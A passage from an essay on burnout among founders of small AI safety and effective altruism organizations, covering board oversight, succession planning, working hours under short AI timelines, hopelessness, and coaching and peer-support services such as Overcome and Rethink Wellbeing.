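For a solo founder, the board may be the only group with the authority to say the workload is too high. The chair can ask at each meeting how many hours the founder has been working, when they last took a full week off and what they could drop. If the founder wants to add a project, the board can ask what work will stop to make room for it. Requiring the board to approve the founder's leave puts dates in the calendar and obliges the board to find cover, though it may seem odd for someone who runs the organization.

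Succession planning can start with a single page. It would name someone who could take charge for a month, and list who can use the bank account, when the next grant report is due, and what notice each employee must get. A very small organization may have no plausible successor, in which case the page should include a plan for the board to close the organization in an orderly way.

Founders can also take bad news to the board. A founder with two months of money left may not want to frighten the staff, and may worry that a funder who finds out will hesitate to give more. A trustee who doesn't control a grant is safer to tell.

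Max Dalton resigned as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organizes EA conferences and runs the EA Forum, while he could still hand over the job. The centre is much larger than the other organizations in these cases. After FTX fell in November 2022, his job changed from building a team to dealing with lawyers, the media and strategic uncertainty at long, unpredictable hours. In the centre's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023), he wrote that he had been close to a crisis despite advice, therapy and support, and that if he struggled on he might "burn out with no handover". He moved to an advisory role, and the boards of the centre's parent organizations committed to appointing an interim director.

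Dalton had also spent some time building a leadership team that could run the centre without him. A solo founder has no such team, so the board would have to hire an outsider, which it could do only if enough money was left.

A founder needs more than a board on paper. Lamerton set up an unofficial board by asking people whose advice he valued and whom he got along with. They met for about an hour each quarter, occasionally commented on documents and talked on Slack, and some later became official trustees. He found it very helpful to have a group to consult when he was otherwise on his own. Other solo founders could set up a similar group in an afternoon. But friends may be reluctant to tell a founder to stop working weekends, and even more reluctant to tell them to step down. In a field this small, they may also be colleagues or future funders.

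Familiarity has advantages too. Ambitious Impact (2025) deliberately has charity founders from its programme, a former co-founder and a former senior staff member on its board, because they know the organization well. Someone who has run a charity will recognise the signs of trouble faster than a stranger. All trustees except the first ones serve three-year terms, which gives the board a regular chance to bring in new people.

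A board that meets for an hour each quarter, with the founder writing both the summary and the agenda, learns what the founder chooses to report. Mehta's last partnership began and ended in about three months, and Dalton went from a job he loved to near-crisis in the same time. Either could have happened almost entirely between two quarterly meetings. When an organization operates inside a fiscal sponsor, the board with legal authority belongs to the sponsor and may barely know the founder.

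A small organization could deal with much of this through a monthly call between the founder and one trustee who isn't a close friend or a funder. The call could take half an hour and cover workload, leave, money and whether the founder still wants the job. The founder would need to agree in advance that the trustee can take a worrying answer to the rest of the board.

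## Working pace, hopelessness and outside support

### Choosing work a founder can keep doing

In *The most common mistakes people make starting EA orgs*, Kat Woods (2025) suggests that founders whose workload is too high change the work itself. Woods is a charity entrepreneur who gives one-off advice calls to people considering starting an AI safety organization and sometimes coaches them afterward, according to *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization*. She used to choose projects entirely for their impact. After burning out a couple of times and nearly giving up on altruism, she concluded that founders burn out if too much of their work is intrinsically painful to them, however much they want the result.

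Woods thinks an organization needs at least two years of commitment, and ideally four to ten, so founders have to like a decent share of the process. She says nobody knows how large that share must be. A founder could list the highest-impact ideas and pick the most enjoyable, or rule out every idea they expect to rate below 8 out of 10 for happiness and pick the most valuable of the rest. They could also pick the most valuable idea overall and delegate the unpleasant parts. The 8-out-of-10 rule depends on founders predicting how happy the work will make them, which first-time founders aren't well placed to do. Someone who loves research may spend three months on payroll and grant reports before realizing how little of the job is research.

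If the example organization with six months of runway delegates work to a part-time administrator for $2,000 a month, its monthly spending rises from $12,000 to $14,000 and its runway falls to about five months. Delegating only the most draining tasks is cheaper. An hour of admin drained John Salter of Overcome about as much as six hours of anything else, so he hired someone to do it. At $40 an hour, one hour of help a week costs less than $200 a month. Salter suggests that people note how they feel before and after each kind of task, because about a fifth of the job often accounts for half of the drain.

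Woods also tells founders to study business in the evenings and at weekends, and to listen to audiobooks while commuting or doing chores. This advice is in tension with her warning about burnout, since trouble switching off was the most common complaint in the Clearer Thinking survey. A founder who needs to learn about hiring could do so during working hours instead, which would mean setting aside other work.

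People can take on too much work even when they enjoy it. In July 2025 Lucas Lewit-Mendes described four or five years of charity projects and advocacy, sometimes for 10 to 15 hours a week, on top of study or a full-time job. The projects were mostly fun and never led to burnout, so it was tempting to keep adding more. But Lewit-Mendes thought that many of them had achieved little and that the workload had probably made it harder to think clearly, and planned to cut back to two or three hours a week. Lewit-Mendes was volunteering rather than running an organization, but a founder who follows Woods's advice could easily overcommit in the same way.

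### Lack of hope, lost trust and constant vigilance

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. People spend their days on something they don't expect to succeed, and they expect to die if it fails. Many people the author knows took weeks or months off and came back with exactly the same problem.

The post's first suggested remedy is for a founder to estimate honestly whether the project can help, and to stop if the chance is too small. If the project is a long shot but still worth trying, the founder needs other reasons to keep going, such as enjoying the process. The post also recommends seeking out hopeful people, reading about people who beat long odds, and spending one to three minutes a day imagining that the plan succeeds.

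It offers two checks on whether hopelessness is the cause. Someone who feels hopeless about most things, not only AI, probably has a low mood that affects everything. Someone who felt fine for years while giving AI safety poor odds should look for another explanation. These checks seem more useful than the daily visualisation. A founder has to keep judging whether the project deserves another year of donors' money, and imagining its success every morning could bias that judgement.

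Stefan Torges also thinks that rest alone rarely cures burnout, but for a different reason. His February 2026 post, the highest-scored under the EA Forum's *Burnout* tag, builds on Anna Salamon's idea that willpower works like credit. The planning part of the mind gets effort from the other parts on credit, which it maintains by giving back something such as meaning, company or a sense of accomplishment. If these rewards never come, the other parts stop cooperating. Torges spent about two years in a job that kept getting slightly better and then slightly worse, until one day he came into the office, tried to start work and could not. He thinks a person can work 70-hour weeks without burning out if the work gives enough back, while someone else can slowly wear out on 35 hours if it doesn't.

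Most people quit a job that gives them so little, but Torges thinks that people in EA often feel unable to, because they believe staying has enormous expected value and their colleagues keep telling them how crucial they are. He recommends that people ask themselves whether leaving is a real possibility, and that even chief executives ask their boards to plan for their possible departure. The founder of a two-person organization may actually be indispensable, which makes the feeling of being unable to leave harder to dispute and a departure plan more urgent.

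Spencer Greenberg says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that watching for danger prepares the body for drastic action and does harm if it never stops. Following every piece of AI news doesn't toughen people up either. He gives the example of a friend who is terrified of flying and flies regularly, but only after studying the weather reports, and who cancels if the forecast looks doubtful. The friend has learned that flying is safe as long as he checks, so he stays afraid. Greenberg advises choosing a few trusted sources, relying on them, and ignoring the rest.

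Greenberg also explains why ordinary therapy can fail to help. A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is to weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought, but a person who has studied AI risk for years has already done that and still finds the risk serious. For hopelessness he recommends behavioural activation, in which people schedule activities they used to enjoy and do them even if they expect no pleasure. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* advises founders to decide first whether the work is worthwhile. Greenberg's approach suggests that a founder who feels too low to face that question could start with a walk and dinner with friends, then reassess the organization a month later.

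The Clearer Thinking survey can't settle whether burnout usually comes from long hours or from lack of hope. Since 59% of respondents reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression, at least half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness. This counts against lack of hope as the usual cause, although someone who had merely stopped believing in a project may have skipped an item that combined hopelessness with depression. Even a perfect overlap wouldn't prove that hopelessness causes burnout, because exhaustion can make people hopeless. The survey also found that 68% had trouble switching off, but this doesn't show that long hours were to blame, because people can lie awake worrying after a seven-hour day.

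### Sixty hours or forty-five

If Torges is right, hours alone don't determine who burns out. But some founders work very long weeks until they crash, and therapists told Rodriguez that they see more of this boom-and-bust cycle the longer people stay in the work. A founder who works 60 hours a week for 18 months and then takes six months off to recover works the same total hours over two years as one who works 45 hours a week throughout.

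| Time since starting | 60 hours a week, then time off | 45 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3,120 hours | 2,340 hours |
| 18 months | 4,680 hours | 3,510 hours |
| 24 months | 4,680 hours | 4,680 hours |
| 27 months, if recovery takes nine months | 4,680 hours | 5,265 hours |

The totals are equal after two years, but the faster founder is ahead at every point before that. This matters to people with short timelines, who expect very advanced AI soon. If work counts for much more before a certain date, an hour in the first year is worth more than an hour in the second.

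In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. He wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported. A founder who accepts the forecast and starts working 60 hours a week instead of 45 in January 2027 could put in 780 more hours by the end of the year.

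In February 2026, Matt Beard, a career advisor at 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, made a moral case for working harder. He argued that ambition should match the scale of the problem, that most altruistic people fall far short of this, and that people working on AI have an obligation to "fight like hell". He also wrote that burnout is real and horrible, and that an hour of deliberate practice a day for a year beats a couple of frantic weekends. One reader replied that longer hours can at most double or triple a person's output, while a better target might multiply it by ten. Those figures are guesses, but people can choose a better target without working 60 hours a week.

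The founder's early lead is also easy to lose. If the founder is so tired in the last six months of the sprint that a fifth of the work needs redoing, that wastes 312 hours. If an employee quits because the founder has become unbearable, finding and training a replacement might take another 200. With these losses and a nine-month recovery, the faster founder is almost 1,100 hours behind after 27 months. A solo founder may have no organization to come back to, because nobody else can run it for half a year.

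A sprint can also be badly timed. The founder who starts sprinting in January 2027 would be away from July to December 2028. If the forecast is a year or so too early, experienced people could be most useful during those months.

Long hours can also make it harder to notice that a plan is bad. *A simple argument for trying less hard* warns that the harder people push toward a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it. A reader of Beard's post had seen this in ambitious friends, who can start out caring about the safety of systems made of many AI agents and end up selling software built from such agents. People can also be biased toward working less. A commenter on *You're Enough* agreed that longer hours don't necessarily raise long-run output, but called this belief suspiciously convenient and thought longer hours would raise output for many people.

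Short timelines are a good reason for a founder to work hard on something with a fixed date, such as a vote on an AI bill, and to book recovery time in advance. They are a weaker reason to work that hard with no end date, particularly when the forecasters changed their minds so much within three months.

### Overcome's coaching for founders

Overcome trains volunteer coaches to help people with insomnia, low mood and similar problems, and selects the coaches with the best results to work with founders. Salter (2024), in *Overcome*, reported that about 15 EA founders had used it by November 2024, at a cost of about $350 each. He said almost all of them had stayed on as clients, compared with about 70% for the average therapist, and he thought each became roughly 10 to 25% more productive. One of them, Sofia Balderson, said the sessions had been essential to her mental health in a year of difficult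 changes.

Salter later gave figures for about two years of the founder programme. In more than half of AIM's charities, at least one founder had resolved a mental health problem with Overcome's help. About 90% of those who did a first session completed the programme, and about half then went on to work on another problem. The programme cost about $80,000 a year, less than the example organization spends in seven months.

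These are Overcome's own figures, and it has no comparison group of founders who wanted coaching and didn't get it. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Overcome has run a controlled trial of insomnia treatment, but not of the founder programme. The completion rate does suggest that busy people found the sessions worth their time. The $350 figure looks too low. Even one year at $80,000, divided among the 30 or so founders Salter mentioned in a comment on Torges's post, comes to about $2,700 each, so the earlier estimate may have left out much of the overhead. At $2,700, the coaching would still be cheap if it kept one founder in ten from burning out.

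Salter found seed money easily but couldn't find lasting support. New founders are broke and reluctant to spend on themselves. Funders interested in mental health mostly work in poor countries, while those who support EA organizations don't want to choose a service for them. Donors think that incubators should pay, and incubators think that donors should. Salter would rather be paid by results than receive another grant, though a commenter pointed out that renewing grants only for projects that make progress is nearly the same. Overcome's best founder coach, who costs about $33,000 a year, was thinking of quitting because the funding was so uncertain that she doubted her job would exist in two years. The programme later stopped accepting new founders because it was full and Salter had to concentrate on funding.

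### Peer groups and unused coaches

Rethink Wellbeing uses a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund to run free groups in which peers guide one another through CBT exercises. Its operations lead wrote in August 2026 that participants in earlier groups seemed to gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week. This is again the provider's own estimate, and it is based on a general audience of ambitious altruists. Rethink Wellbeing planned to make AI safety one of its top priorities for a round of groups in November. If Greenberg is right, those groups would need to adapt the exercise about weighing the evidence.

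Founders can also form a peer circle without a provider to run it. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described working groups in which people responsible for the same problem at different organizations met regularly to compare what they were seeing. The groups weren't intended as support groups, but the commenter no longer felt alone with a difficult problem. Five founders could meet the same way to discuss late grants, first hires and boards. Many founders would find this easier than joining a group to discuss their feelings, though those might come up too.

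Salter says that talking openly to peers has helped the founders he has coached more than any other advice. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* recommends asking hopeless friends to talk about their hopelessness less, at least for a while. Founders can follow both recommendations by talking with peers mostly about problems they can do something about. For example, discussing how to tell an employee that the money is running out will probably help more than discussing whether humanity will survive.

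People can burn out even when they are surrounded by others in their field. In the summer of 2026, the Generator Residency brought people to Constellation's Berkeley offices, where they worked around staff from many of the main AI safety organizations. One resident saw a fair amount of burnout there and some isolation. In one case, a well-connected newcomer who had been ready to make a major life change burned out quickly and moved back toward a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from private life, and in Berkeley people talked about AI safety over lunch, at home with housemates and at parties. These are one person's observations of an unusually intense place, but they suggest that moving to a hub may not help a founder rest, even one who is lonely at home, as Alfie Lamerton was while working remotely. Joining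 a football team or spending time with an old friend who doesn't work on AI might help more.

Some coaches have room for more clients. One coach who has worked with people in EA for nearly five years had received perhaps a dozen inquiries outside conferences and taken on fewer than half of them. The coach counted 80 providers in an online directory and 122 members in a chat channel for coaches and therapists. Overcome, by contrast, had more demand from founders than it could meet. It was free and reached founders through their incubators and by word of mouth, whereas a founder using a directory has to find time to search, judge strangers' profiles and usually pay.

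Other obstacles are harder to remove. Julian Hazell looked through the existing directories for a therapist and didn't find them very helpful. Rethink Wellbeing says it struggles to reach people who don't read the forums, even with a free service. Founders may also worry that a funder will hear they sought help, since everyone in the field seems to know everyone else. If Torges is right that the people most at risk have learned to override their own distress, they may also be the last to book a call. An incubator could avoid some of these problems by giving every founder a first session as a normal part of the programme.

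### Whether great founders need help

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd defends outside support for founders against the objection that it is wasted effort because great founders make things happen regardless. He grants that many founders succeed without incubators or generous starting capital, but replies that the startup incubator Y Combinator has still produced some great companies and that extra help is unlikely to do harm. He adds that some capable people lack access to the offices where grantmakers spend their time. Kidd thinks he would have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22.

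Kidd's reply was about money, contacts and incubators, but it partly applies to mental health care too. With such care, a founder who would have succeeded anyway might succeed sooner, or still want the job afterwards. Salter says his best coach supports founders whose charities have combined budgets in the tens of millions and include several of the best known in EA. This is evidence against the idea that only weak founders ask for coaching, though it doesn't prove that coaching helped those charities.
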